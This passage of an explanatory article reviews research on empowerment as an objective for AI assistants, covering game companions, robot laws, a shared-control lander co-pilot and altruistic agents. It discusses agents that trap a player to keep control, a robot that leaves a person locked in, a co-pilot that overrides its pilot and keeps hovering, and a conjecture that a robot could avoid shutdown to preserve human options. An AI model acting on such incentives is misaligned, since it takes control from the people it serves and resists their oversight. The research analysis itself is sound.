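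This does not prove that training on ratings makes chatbots more disempowering. People choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The team tested a preference model directly. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring ones. These were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. The preference model was trained to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may have offset some of the users' preference for agreement, but not enough to make the selected answers clearly less disempowering than random ones. All the data came from one company's chatbot, and the AI grader was noisy enough that the test could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

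Sharma and colleagues suggest adding empowerment, in their sense, to what preference models reward. Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing the ratings with a simulation in which a language model plays a user with a written task. The assistant has to find out what the task is, and a separate judge who can read the task decides whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then earn nothing by fooling the simulated user. A coding assistant would have a reason to fix bugs that the user had missed, because hidden tests would catch them. Before each conversation, someone would still have to write down what the user wants from it.

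## Three kinds of empowerment in place of Asimov's laws

Video game designers also have to help people without knowing what they will want. Many games give the player a companion, a computer-controlled character that fights and explores alongside them. Most companions follow hand-written rules and behave foolishly in situations the rules do not cover. *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) replaced the rules with a score that combined three empowerment values, including the player's. This was among the first designs in which an agent acted to increase someone else's empowerment.

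### A companion in a dungeon game

The researchers wanted the companion to keep the player able to play, to support them without getting in the way, and to preserve itself so that it could go on helping. Before each move, it scores every available action:

score = α_P · E_P + α_T · E_T + α_C · E_C

E_P is the player's empowerment after the action, and E_C is the companion's own. E_T is *transfer empowerment*, the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to the player's later sensor readings. If the companion is too far away to affect the player, E_P doesn't help it choose an action, but it can increase E_T by coming back within range. Range need not mean physical distance, since a companion that can unlock doors from a terminal might help most by staying there. The companion cannot know what the player will do next, so it averages over their possible moves. The researchers chose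 weights of 0.5 for E_P, 0.3 for E_T and 0.2 for E_C by trial and error. They call the method *coupled empowerment maximisation*.

They tried it in a simple dungeon game where the player moves through rooms and corridors to reach a goal. The player, the companion and the enemies take turns to move one square, shoot or do nothing. When an enemy was about to kill the player, the companion shot the enemy, because a dead player has no empowerment. The companion did this with any positive weight on the player's empowerment, whatever the other two weights were. With a weight of zero, it had no reason to step in, because its own sensor did not register the player's health.

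A narrow corridor offers few places to go, so a companion that maximised only its own empowerment would have stayed in the middle of a room. With a transfer weight of 0.3 or more, the companion followed the player through the corridor. It also tended to stay diagonal to the player, close by but out of the way. In the hardest scene, enemies threatened both of them at once. If the player could survive a hit, the companion dodged, let the player take the shot, killed the player's attacker and then dealt with its own. If the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself to save the player.

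Some of this behaviour required changes to the method. In most games, wounded characters move and shoot as well as healthy ones until they die, so the companion ignored injuries that would not be fatal within the few steps it looked ahead. Guckelsberger and colleagues had it calculate as if a wounded character's actions failed with a probability equal to the share of health lost. On an open grid, this gives a player 2.32 bits of one-step empowerment at full health and 1 bit at half health. The companion also tended to flee from the player, because it assumed the player was as likely to shoot it as to do anything else. The researchers made it disregard player actions that would probably kill it. Both changes add human judgements missing from the formula, that injuries matter before they are fatal and that the player is a friend.

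The evidence for the companion comes from a handful of scenes that its designers built and described. They did not test it with human players or measure how often it helped anyone win. They also warn that the weights might not suit another game.

### The same formula with a minus sign

If the player's empowerment has a negative weight, the formula describes an opponent. *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues, 2016) suggested this but gave only imagined examples, such as a drawing program that challenges its human partner by taking away the warm colours. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) tried it in the dungeon game. With weights of 0.5 on its own empowerment and −0.5 on the player's, an opponent with a long-range weapon stayed in its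 own area and killed the player only if they came in. With weights of 0.1 and −1, it hunted the player down.

The researchers then gave an opponent the ability to heal. The opponent pushed the player into lava and, when the player was nearly dead, healed them just enough to keep them alive but too weak to escape. It could still control a living player, which raised its own empowerment. When the researchers lowered the weight on the opponent's own empowerment, it let the player die. An assistant with a positive weight on its own empowerment has the same incentive to control people, although the weight on the person's empowerment counteracts it.

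### Asimov's laws and the problem of language

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov introduced the Three Laws of Robotics in a 1942 story, "Runaround". In paraphrase, they are:

1. A robot must not hurt a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey people, unless that would break the First Law.
3. It must protect itself, unless that would break the First or Second Law.

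In the story, a robot runs in circles because an order sends it towards a danger that the Third Law requires it to avoid. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) notes that such conflicts and loopholes were Asimov's point.

Asimov compared his laws to what people require of any tool: safety, compliance and robustness. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) accepted these aims but objected to expressing them in words. A robot perceives the world so differently from a person that "harm" may not correspond to anything it senses. Even a robot that understood language as well as people do would find it ambiguous, since people still argue in court about what counts as harm. The Second Law is especially demanding because the robot would have to interpret any order people gave it.

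The part of this objection about understanding is weaker now, because AI models can apply written rules to a scene. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge instructions in everyday situations and compared its answers with people's. It agreed with people 85.1% of the time with Asimov's laws in the prompt, and 83.6% of the time with no rules, when the researchers asked only whether the instruction was undesirable. The laws added little, presumably because the model had already learned roughly what people consider harmful. But ambiguity is still a problem. Read strictly, the First Law could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, and under one of the team's own sets of rules the model objected to cutting a banana because the banana was fragile.

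### Three quantities for three laws

Salge and Polani proposed three channel capacities instead, which a robot could calculate without any language:

- Human empowerment: E_H = max over p(aₕⁿ) of I(Aₕⁿ ; Sₕ)
- Human-to-robot transfer empowerment: E_HR = max over p(aₕⁿ) of I(Aₕⁿ ; Sᵣ)
- Robot empowerment: E_R = max over p(aᵣⁿ) of I(Aᵣⁿ ; Sᵣ)

The notation is that of the 2005 definition, with subscripts for the human and the robot.

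| Asimov's law | Replacement | How the robot can raise it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First: protect people | Human empowerment | Remove threats and obstacles, and keep out of the way |
| Second: obey | Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | Stay within the person's influence and respond predictably |
| Third: protect itself | Robot empowerment | Avoid damage, tight spaces and shutdown |

To illustrate the quantities, they simulated one person and one robot on a flat floor and mapped the value of each quantity for every position of the robot. In the scene for human empowerment, a laser beam blocks the person's path but does not affect the robot. Human empowerment is highest where the robot blocks the beam and lets the person past. It is low when the robot is right next to the person and in the way. Human empowerment is only an approximate replacement for the First Law, because pain that leaves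 someone's abilities intact does not lower it. The game companion had the same problem with injuries.

In another scene, a safety device switches the robot off when it gets too close to the person. The robot's own empowerment is then zero, so that term drives it away from people. The transfer term draws it back towards the edge of the shutdown zone. By moving towards the robot or away from it there, the person can decide whether it stops, and this influence raises transfer empowerment.

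The game companion's transfer term measured the companion's influence on the player, but Salge and Polani prefer to measure the person's influence on the robot, for two reasons. First, a robot can increase the person's influence by making its own responses more reliable, whereas people should not have to adapt their behaviour to the robot. Second, the more control the robot has over a shared variable, the less is left for the person, so rewarding the robot's influence could encourage it to take control away from them.

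They also simulated a robot that copies the person's movements whenever it can see them. Transfer empowerment was high where the robot had a clear view, because the person could steer it by moving. Salge and Polani suggest that people could learn such responses and use them to direct the robot. But transfer empowerment depends only on how consistently the robot responds, so a robot that always went left when someone pointed right would score as well as one that always went right.

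These maps show which positions score well, but not how a robot would behave if it acted on all three values together. The game companion acted on three values, although its transfer term measured influence in the opposite direction. The paper also describes a physical robot that used its own empowerment to avoid tight passages while following a person, but programmers had written the person-following behaviour by hand. The claim that the three quantities together would make a robot behave in the spirit of Asimov's laws rests mainly on argument, and Salge and Polani do not present them as a complete account of ethical behaviour.

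### A person behind a door

The weights strongly affect how the three values combine. Suppose a person is in a one-square cell whose door opens onto a large room. The door stays open only while the robot stands on a switch in an alcove with one exit. The robot could instead stand against the wall by the cell's window, where it can see which way the person tries to move and go the same way. Or it could go to the middle of the room. The person and the robot each have the five moves from the earlier grid example, and each senses only its own position. (If both could sense everything, human empowerment and transfer empowerment would be identical.) The table gives the one-step values in bits, followed by the total score for three sets of weights, with each set listed in the order human, transfer, robot.

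| Robot's choice | Human | Transfer | Robot | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | 0.7 / 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the door open | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | **0.85** | 0.90 |
| Copy the person at the window | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | **1.00** | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| Go to the middle of the room | 0 | 0 | 2.32 | 0.46 | 0.35 | **1.86** |

With the first set of weights, taken from the game companion, the robot leaves the person locked in and copies their movements outside the window. It opens the door only if the weight on human empowerment exceeds the robot's own weight plus twice the transfer weight. Over longer horizons, the companion's weights favour opening the door, by 1.63 to 1.58 over two steps and by 3.29 to 2.58 over five, because the door gives the person access to more of the room as the horizon grows.

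Salge and Polani discuss how to choose the weights but do not settle it. They reject a strict ranking like Asimov's because there will almost always be some small gain in human empowerment to pursue, so the robot would never get to the other two quantities. They also find the ranking implausible in extreme cases, since a robot that followed the laws strictly would let every robot on Earth be destroyed rather than scratch one person.

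They suggest that the other two quantities matter because both protect human empowerment in the long run. A broken robot cannot rescue anyone, and an unresponsive one does not extend what a person can do. If so, a robot that maximised human empowerment over a long enough horizon might look after itself and respond to people without separate terms for either. It would then have no reason of its own to avoid being switched off, but it might still avoid it if it calculated that the person would have more options with the robot running. This is a conjecture, and their simulations looked only a few steps ahead.

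Empowerment quickly becomes impractical to compute over longer horizons, and Salge and Polani consider the method best suited to immediate matters such as not obstructing someone. They give the example of environmental laws, which restrict what people can do now to prevent damage later. A robot with a short horizon would count the restriction but not the damage prevented.

The robot also needs to recognise people and model what they can do and perceive. While it is learning, it may avoid them because it cannot yet predict their behaviour, which lowers its empowerment. Salge and Polani suggest that such robots might need something like the socialisation that children and animals go through. They also use an open-loop definition of empowerment, which cannot properly represent a person and a robot reacting to each other as they act, even though the transfer term is meant to encourage reliable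 reactions.

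## Shared control of a simulated lander without inferring the goal

Salge and Polani had not tested their three quantities with people. Three years later, Polani worked with Yuqing Du, Stas Tiomkin and others on "assistance via empowerment" (AvE), which uses only the first quantity, human empowerment. They compared AvE with goal inference in a simulation, then tested it with people playing a video game. As far as they knew, nobody had successfully used empowerment to assist real users before.

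### Empowerment as a bonus

AvE trains an assistant by reinforcement learning on a reward with two parts:

R(s) = R_original(s) + c · E_human(s)

R_original covers whatever the assistant should do regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. E_human is an estimate of the person's empowerment in state s, and the coefficient c sets its weight.

Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, B leads to one place, and C and D both lead to another. A robot that wrongly guesses that the person wants B would leave C shut. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens B and C. Opening A or D as well would not increase empowerment, because the person cannot fit through A and D leads to the same place as C.

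### Measuring spread instead of information

On a grid, the assistant can estimate empowerment by trying random action sequences and counting the different outcomes, as Salge and colleagues did in 2014. This breaks down when positions vary continuously, because almost every attempt ends somewhere slightly new. More accurate methods were too slow to run while a person was playing. Du and colleagues therefore used a stand-in:

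1. From the current state, simulate N runs of T random actions each. These runs are called *rollouts*.
2. Record the final state of each rollout.
3. Put all the numbers that describe the final states into one list, x₁ to x_M, and compute their variance around their mean x̄.

spread(s) = (1/M) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

They compared this measure with known empowerment values for a swinging pendulum. Both were highest when the pendulum was upright and fairly low when it had too little energy to swing over the top.

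Unlike the original definition, the stand-in does not subtract the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. It reflects only how spread out the outcomes are, so it counts randomness as control. A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper gave the example of a wheelchair that tries to empower its user. The wheelchair might prefer jaywalking to using a pedestrian crossing, because jaywalking can end in many ways, whereas someone who uses the crossing almost certainly reaches the other side. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-in assumes noise is small and about the same everywhere.

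Spread also measures how far apart the outcomes are rather than how many there are. Someone who can reach only two points on a line, at −10 and 10, has one bit of empowerment and a spread of 100. Someone who can reach all 21 whole-numbered points from −10 to 10 has 4.39 bits, but if each point is equally likely, the spread is only about 37. Because the formula pools all the coordinates, it can also give a high score to someone with no options. If every rollout ends at the same point, 0 metres across and 10 metres up, the pooled list has equal numbers of zeros and tens and a variance of 25.

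### A person hemmed in by blocks

Du and colleagues ran the comparison with goal inference on a grid, in 100 trials with random goals. A simulated person headed straight for a goal square, but blocks too heavy for them to move stood in the way. The assistant could see the person and the blocks but not the goal, and it could move a block to any free square next to that block. The person started either in a corner behind two blocks or in the centre with a block on each of four sides, and failed if they did not reach the goal within 1,000 steps.

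The goal-inference assistant updated its probabilities for the candidate goals after each of the person's moves. One version had two candidates, one of them correct. Another had two candidates, both wrong. In a third, every square was a candidate, which made the person's behaviour much more ambiguous. The empowerment assistant, which had no candidate goals, sampled 1,000 action sequences and took the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of the person and the blocks.

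| Assistant | Success, corner | Steps, corner | Success, centre | Steps, centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers it, two candidates, goal included | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers it, two candidates, goal missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers it, every square a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
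| Spread | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |

With a short and correct list, goal inference was the better method. It always succeeded, and people starting in the centre needed 4.80 steps with the empowerment assistant but only 2.57 with goal inference. With a wrong or very long list, it failed in up to half of the trials. (The step counts leave out failures, so the 2.27 steps in the fourth row describe only the half of the trials that went well.)

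In the typical failure, the assistant was mistaken or unsure about the goal and put a block on top of it. The person walked up to the block and waited, so the assistant learned nothing more and left the block where it was. An empowerment assistant would have moved it, because a block next to the person limits where they can go. Du and colleagues suggest a hybrid that switches to empowerment when goal inference gets stuck like this.

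This is a weakness of goal inference, but the experiment exaggerates it. The assistant could not ask questions and the person could not complain. The person waiting beside a block is also good evidence that the goal is underneath it, which an assistant with a better model of the person would have used. The paper does not explain exactly how the assistant updated its probabilities, which one reviewer asked about. The grid also suited empowerment, because the person always began trapped and freeing them always helped. A harder test would have put the goal at the end of a narrow tunnel, where the person would have fewer options than in the open.

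Newer systems also do more to handle goals missing from the list. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant for people steering a robot remotely. The assistant revises its list of candidate goals during the task and generates code to help with each one, so it can help with new tasks, although the person still has to correct its finer mistakes.

### Two pilots, one lander

The second test used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. The player can turn the main engine on or off and fire a thruster to the left, to the right or not at all, which makes six possible actions. The game is hard for people because the craft moves fast and the controls are crude. It ends when the craft lands, crashes, leaves the screen or runs out of time.

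Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already built a co-pilot for this game that cannot see the flags. It learns the value of each action, given the state of the craft and what the pilot is pressing. It then chooses the action most like the pilot's among those that are good enough, with the threshold set by a tolerance α between 0 and 1. If the best action has a value of 10 and the worst 0, a co-pilot with α = 0.6 accepts any action with a value of at least 4. At α = 0 it always takes the best action, and at α = 1 it never interferes. In a study with 12 people, each landed significantly more often and crashed less with the co-pilot than alone.

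Du and colleagues trained co-pilots of this kind with and without an empowerment bonus, which they computed as the spread in the craft's position over ten rollouts. Both kinds earned a reward for landing between the flags and could use the pilot's last 20 inputs. Inferring where the pilot was heading would therefore help them earn the reward, even without an explicit list of goals. A reviewer pointed out that this looks like a combination of goal-directed and goal-free help. The lander experiments show what empowerment adds to implicit goal inference, whereas the grid experiment compared empowerment with goal inference.

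The first tests used four simulated pilots. The idle pilot did nothing. The laggy one repeated its last action 85% of the time, and the noisy one chose a wrong action 30% of the time. The sideways pilot steered towards the flags but never used the main engine. For each pilot, the table gives the percentage of successful landings with the best co-pilot of each type over 100 games, averaged over ten training runs.

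| Pilot | Alone | Co-pilot without bonus | Co-pilot with bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idle | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Laggy | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Noisy | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Sideways | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The bonus helped the noisy pilot most, perhaps because the co-pilot kept the craft slow and level, so a single wrong input did less damage. The laggy pilot gained nothing from the bonus but did well with either co-pilot. For comparison, a simulated pilot with none of these handicaps landed 58.2% of the time on its own.

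Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then took part in the main study. After 25 practice games, each played 50 games with each co-pilot, without being told how the two differed. The researchers varied which co-pilot came first so that practice would not favour either. Both co-pilots had already trained for 500 games with the laggy pilot and went on learning as people played. Participants landed successfully in 17% of games without the bonus and 33% with it, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.0001).

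The study had no condition in which people played without a co-pilot, so it does not show how much either co-pilot helped. This matters because the noisy simulated pilot did worse with the ordinary co-pilot than by itself.

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements about each co-pilot. The last column adjusts for the number of questions.

| Statement | With bonus | Without bonus | Adjusted p-value |
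| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.007 |
| It increased my performance | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.21 |
| I had sufficient control over the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.175 |
| It often overrode useful controls | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.371 |
| It provided too much assistance | 3.15 | 3.95 | 0.84 |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. The ratings for control, which the bonus is supposed to increase, favoured the bonus, but with 20 people the evidence is weak. When asked directly whether they preferred the co-pilot with the bonus and did better with it, people gave an average of 4.9, and the most common answer was 7.

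Their comments help explain the mixed ratings. The co-pilot with the bonus kept the craft steadier and slower but gave people less control over the left and right thrusters. Most of them managed despite this, because a slow craft is easier to guide to the flags. The ordinary co-pilot stabilised the craft less reliably and sometimes took over, in one case swinging it left while the player was trying to go right. The bonus seems to have reduced people's control over individual thrusts while increasing their control over where the craft ended up.

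### Why the co-pilot hovers

The lander results depend on keeping the coefficient c small. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated pilots, and 0.001 worked best. Higher values generally made the co-pilot put more weight on stability. When c was too high, the co-pilot overrode the pilot and kept the craft hovering, so it never landed.

The reward explains this. A craft in open air can go in many directions, so its rollouts end far apart. It has less room near the ground, and once it lands, the game ends and the pilot can do nothing more. Suppose a landing is worth 100 points, the rollouts of a hovering craft have a spread of 1 at every step, and the discount factor is 0.99. Hovering for a full 1,000-step game is then worth about 100c, where c is the weight on the spread. That is 0.1 points at c = 0.001, so the co-pilot should land, but 1,000 points at c = 10, so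 it should stay in the air. A 100-point penalty for running out of time would make no difference, because discounting over 1,000 steps reduces it to less than 0.01 points.

The stand-in for empowerment may make the hovering problem worse, because height alone could raise the bonus if the program pools the coordinates as the published formula does. But exact empowerment would also favour hovering here, since a pilot has no empowerment once the game has ended.

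One possible explanation for the failure is that the settings were wrong. The co-pilot behaved well at a lower coefficient, and it may have hovered because the rollouts cover only a short stretch of flight and nothing happens in the game after landing. A real lander has limited fuel, and its crew have a mission to carry out on the ground. Over a long enough horizon, hovering leads to a crash that ends all their options, while landing safely opens up new ones.

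Stephen Zhao disagrees that the problem is just a matter of settings. In an online discussion of the experiment, Zhao argued that human empowerment "is not a safe target for optimization", since people sometimes want to use up their options. Zhao had considered a research project on human empowerment and decided against it partly because of this problem. In the experiment, the pilot wants to land, but the bonus discourages landing. Choosing a better horizon is also hard. If it is too short, the assistant ignores later benefits, and if it is too long, the assistant never lets people use up their options, for example by spending money.

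A co-pilot with a longer horizon would probably land the craft, but perhaps not when or where the pilot wanted. The pilot can choose between landing sites only while in the air with fuel left, so the co-pilot might delay landing until the fuel ran low. It would also favor the site that offered the most options afterwards, which might not be the one between the flags.

The experiment cannot settle the disagreement. Du and colleagues report the effect of changing the coefficient but not of changing the horizon, and in this game no horizon would make landing the more empowering choice, because landing ends the game. A better test would limit the fuel, let the pilot keep acting after landing, and vary how far ahead the co-pilot looks.

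The experiment shows that changing the coefficient is not a complete answer. The researchers could find a good value only because they knew the pilots wanted to land and they could count the landings. They also needed the landing reward to outweigh the bonus. An assistant for people whose goals are unknown would have no success rate to tune the coefficient against and no task reward to outweigh the bonus.

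Co-pilots trained without empowerment can also stabilise too much. Participants in Reddy and colleagues' earlier study complained that the co-pilot stabilised the craft too aggressively and slowed its descent. Its reward had no empowerment bonus, but it did penalise speed and tilt. Like empowerment, these penalties were meant to help any pilot, wherever they wanted to land.

Later researchers have looked for other ways to help without committing to a goal. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) say that AvE typically performs worse than methods that infer the goal, because it does not directly help the person reach it. However, AvE was not one of the three control methods they compared. Their co-pilot takes over only when its action is better than the pilot's for every possible goal. This would prevent a crash but should not block a well-flown descent, which is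 the right move for at least one landing site. In a Lunar Lander study with eight people, participants preferred this co-pilot to flying alone and to one that was always active. To compare actions, the co-pilot needs an expert program that has learned the value of each action for each goal, so someone still has to specify the range of possible goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* keeps empowerment as the objective but replaces the random rollouts with a learned estimate, which does better than AvE in the tests described later.

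## Agents trained to increase another agent's choices

Du and colleagues rewarded their co-pilots for landing between the flags, with only a small bonus for empowerment. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques used no task reward in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021; published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022). They trained an *altruistic* agent whose reward is a measure of how many options another agent, the *leader*, has. The leader has its own goal, which the altruist never learns. They tested the idea in three kinds of simulated environment, with artificial agents in both roles.

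### Three versions of choice

The researchers call their measure *choice*, and they define it in three ways. *Discrete choice* is the number of different states the leader could be in n steps from now:

DCⁿ(s) = number of states s′ with P(Sₜ₊ₙ = s′ | Sₜ = s) > 0

Here S is the leader's own state, such as its position. This is easy to interpret but hard to compute when there are many states, and it gives a state that the leader will almost never reach the same weight as one it reaches half the time. *Entropic choice* takes the probabilities into account:

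ECⁿ(s) = H(Sₜ₊ₙ | Sₜ = s)

The entropy is never more than the logarithm of the count, and the two are equal when every reachable state is equally likely. *Immediate choice* is cheaper still. It looks one step ahead and assumes that each action leads to a different state, so the entropy of the next state is just the entropy of the leader's next action:

IC(s) = H(πₗ(a | s))

where πₗ is the leader's policy. The altruist then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the discounted sum of one of these scores over the states that the leader passes through.

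In a deterministic environment, the logarithm of discrete choice equals the leader's empowerment, provided the count covers every action sequence available to the leader. Entropic choice then equals effective empowerment, because the leader's actions leave no uncertainty about the outcome. When the environment is random, measures of choice include chance variation as if the leader controlled it, as the rollout spread did in the lander experiment.

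The table compares the measures, in bits, over two steps on the grid from the earlier examples. The count covers any moves the leader might make. In the last row, a machine drops the leader on one of 13 squares at random, regardless of the leader's moves.

| Leader's situation | Log of discrete choice | Entropic choice | Immediate choice | Empowerment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open grid, moves at random | 3.70 | 3.54 | 2.32 | 3.70 |
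| Open grid, always goes north | 3.70 | 0 | 0 | 3.70 |
| Locked cell, moves at random | 0 | 0 | 2.32 | 0 |
| Moved by the machine, tries to move at random | 3.70 | 3.70 | 2.32 | 0 |

Immediate choice assumes that different actions have different results. That assumption fails in a prison cell, so a prisoner pushing at the walls gets the same score as someone in an open field. The machine is a problem for all three versions. Yang and colleagues observe that choice depends on the helped agent's states and ignores its actions. They make the same criticism of side-effect measures based on which states remain reachable. A state can remain reachable because other agents or outside forces bring it about, even as the agent's own actions matter less and less. An altruist scored on choice has no reason to prefer a leader who walks to 13 places over one who is carried to them. It would avoid carrying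 the leader to the same place every time, since that leaves only one reachable state.

### A door and a tunnel

The first environments were small grids. In one, the exit from the leader's room is a door that only the altruist can open, using a switch. The altruist is rewarded only for how many squares the leader can reach, so it learns to open the door without knowing that the leader's goal is on the other side.

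The horizon n sets how many steps of the leader's options the score includes, and so how close the leader must be to the door before opening it changes the score. If the leader is four steps from the doorway, a three-step count is the same whether the door is open or shut. The altruist might still learn to open the door, because the count will differ later if the leader walks up to it. The altruist's discount factor determines how much that later difference matters.

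In a second grid, the leader's goal was in a narrow tunnel, and a short-sighted altruist stood in the entrance and kept the leader out. A leader in a tunnel can only go forwards, go back or stay put, so the altruist scored better by keeping the leader in the open.

A small map makes the arithmetic clear. Suppose a room of 3 by 3 squares has a tunnel four squares long leading off the middle of one side, with the leader's goal at the far end. The altruist can stand in the first square of the tunnel or step into an alcove that only it can use. If it blocks the tunnel, the leader walks up to the entrance and waits there. If it steps aside, the leader goes to the far end and stays. An altruist that cares about later steps nearly as much as the current one is in effect comparing those two final positions:

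| Horizon (steps) | Squares in reach, waiting at the blocked entrance | Squares in reach, at the end of the open tunnel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 |
| 6 | 9 | 11 |
| 7 | 13 − 4 = 9 | 13 |

With a horizon of five steps or fewer, the altruist scores higher by blocking the entrance. With a longer horizon, it scores higher by stepping aside, because the leader can get back from the end of the tunnel to enough of the room. The leader can reach at most nine squares when the entrance is blocked, while the open map has 13.

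In Franzmeyer and colleagues' experiment, a longer horizon also made the altruist let the leader in. But the horizon needed depends on the map. If the room in the example were 5 by 5 squares, the altruist would need to look nine steps ahead instead of six. As with the lander's coefficient, only someone who knows the leader's goal can check whether the horizon is right.

A longer horizon also works only if the leader can come back. Suppose a one-way gate at the tunnel entrance shuts behind the leader. The leader can then reach at most four squares from the far end, however many steps the altruist counts, so the altruist always scores higher by blocking the entrance. The lander had the same problem because landing ended the game.

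### Gathering apples together

The second environment was level-based foraging, an existing test of cooperation in which agents move around a grid collecting apples. Some apples take more than one agent to pick up, so the leader can collect them only when the altruist is beside them too. The altruist isn't told which apple the leader is heading for, so it has to learn to follow the leader's movements and be in the right place.

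The link between more choice and more help is less obvious here than in the door example, but counting the outcomes for a leader standing next to an apple can show it. Alone, the leader has four possible outcomes. It can stay put or step in three directions, since the apple blocks the fourth, and trying to pick up the apple changes nothing. If the altruist is also next to the apple, picking it up becomes a fifth outcome. This only works if the count includes the apples as well as the leader's position.

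For comparison, the researchers trained supervised agents that were rewarded when the leader succeeded, which gave them information the altruist lacked. The altruist performed about as well as these agents. This is a stronger result than the one from the door task, because helping here takes continual coordination with a moving partner. But the task also suits the method, since the leader cannot collect a shared apple without first gaining the option to collect it.

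### Protecting the leader in a game of tag

In the third environment, a game of tag, adversaries chase the leader around an open area, and the leader loses reward whenever they catch it. The altruistic agents can get in the adversaries' way. Counting states is impractical because positions vary continuously, so the altruists' reward is immediate choice, the entropy of the leader's next action.

Immediate choice works as a sign of safety because danger narrows what a sensible leader will do. When an adversary is close behind, the leader may have only one good direction to run. A leader that picks one of five moves 90% of the time, and splits the rest evenly among the other four, has an immediate choice of 0.67 bits. If no adversary is near and the leader has no reason to favour any move, its immediate choice is 2.32 bits. Altruists can therefore increase the leader's immediate choice by keeping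 adversaries away.

The altruists protected the leader better than supervised agents, which were trained on the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because the altruists got feedback more often. The supervised agents got feedback only when an adversary caught the leader, whereas the altruists' score changed at every step as the danger rose and fell. If adversaries catch the leader once in 100 steps, a supervised agent gets one penalty and must work out which of its earlier moves caused it.

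The test measured how often the adversaries caught the leader, which the supervised agents' reward already counted, so a supervised agent that had learned the best possible behaviour could not have lost on that measure. The agents trained to increase the leader's choices did better because their reward was easier to learn from, and a supervised agent with more training or more frequent feedback might catch up. The result therefore doesn't show that leaders are better off with helpers that ignore their goals. It does matter for the proposal, discussed in the next section, to train much more general AI systems in this way, since rewards for helping people are often rare and late.

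Immediate choice, like effective empowerment, depends on the leader's habits, so an altruist could raise its reward by making the leader less sure of what to do. The altruist probably had little opportunity to do this in tag, because the leader became predictable mainly when an adversary approached. An assistant that talks to people would have more opportunities to make them unsure.

### What the altruist has to know

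"Altruistic" here means that the trained agents' reward measures the leader's options. The agents have no estimate of the leader's welfare and no competing interest to give up, whereas altruism in people usually involves caring about someone's welfare, and often giving something up for them.

That reward needs no labels of what the leader wants or whether the altruist helped, but it does require a model of the leader. To calculate discrete or entropic choice, the altruist has to predict where the leader can go, including that it cannot open the door by itself. For immediate choice, the altruist needs the leader's action probabilities, or an estimate of them from watching it. The altruist cannot settle on a wrong goal, but an error in its model of the leader's abilities can still mislead it. If it wrongly believed that the leader could open the door, it would see no benefit in opening it.

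Someone also has to choose which agents the altruist should help. In the game of tag, an altruist rewarded for increasing the adversaries' options would help them corner the leader. Yang and colleagues point out that earlier work on helping without knowing the recipient's goals mostly studied one assistant and one recipient, or treated everyone else as an adversary. Ignoring the adversaries' interests does no obvious harm in tag, because their purpose is to catch the leader.

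*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* requires the designer to name the agent whose empowerment the altruistic policy should increase. The policy uses an approximation of full empowerment instead of choice. In one simulation, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two motor-driven pendulums. When each pursued its own empowerment and one motor was much stronger, the stronger pendulum tended to swing upright and hold the weaker one back. When the right-hand pendulum instead acted to maximise the left-hand one's empowerment, the left-hand one got upright across a much wider range of motor strengths. The right-hand pendulum helped most when its motor was strong.

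The pendulum is an easier test of help than Franzmeyer and colleagues' environments in one respect. The left-hand pendulum was trying to maximise its own empowerment, so it had the same objective as its helper. The leaders in the grid, the foraging task and the game of tag had other goals, and the altruist's score could fail to match how well they achieved them, as happened at the tunnel.

Another simulation involved a flock of 100 agents that tend to line up with their neighbours. The researchers designated one as the leader and had the other 99 maximise its empowerment, measured as control over its own heading. The 99 lined up with each other while the leader moved in the opposite direction. They increased the leader's empowerment by giving up their own freedom of direction. The leader had no special need or ability, and the same formula would have made the flock serve any other member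 the researchers chose.

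## The argument that empowering people is almost enough for alignment

Franzmeyer and colleagues defended their measure by arguing from instrumental convergence that more options will probably help the leader, whatever its goal. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) applied the same reasoning to AI systems more capable than people. He argued that such a system could be safe without a detailed model of human values, as long as it empowered people.

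### The argument in steps

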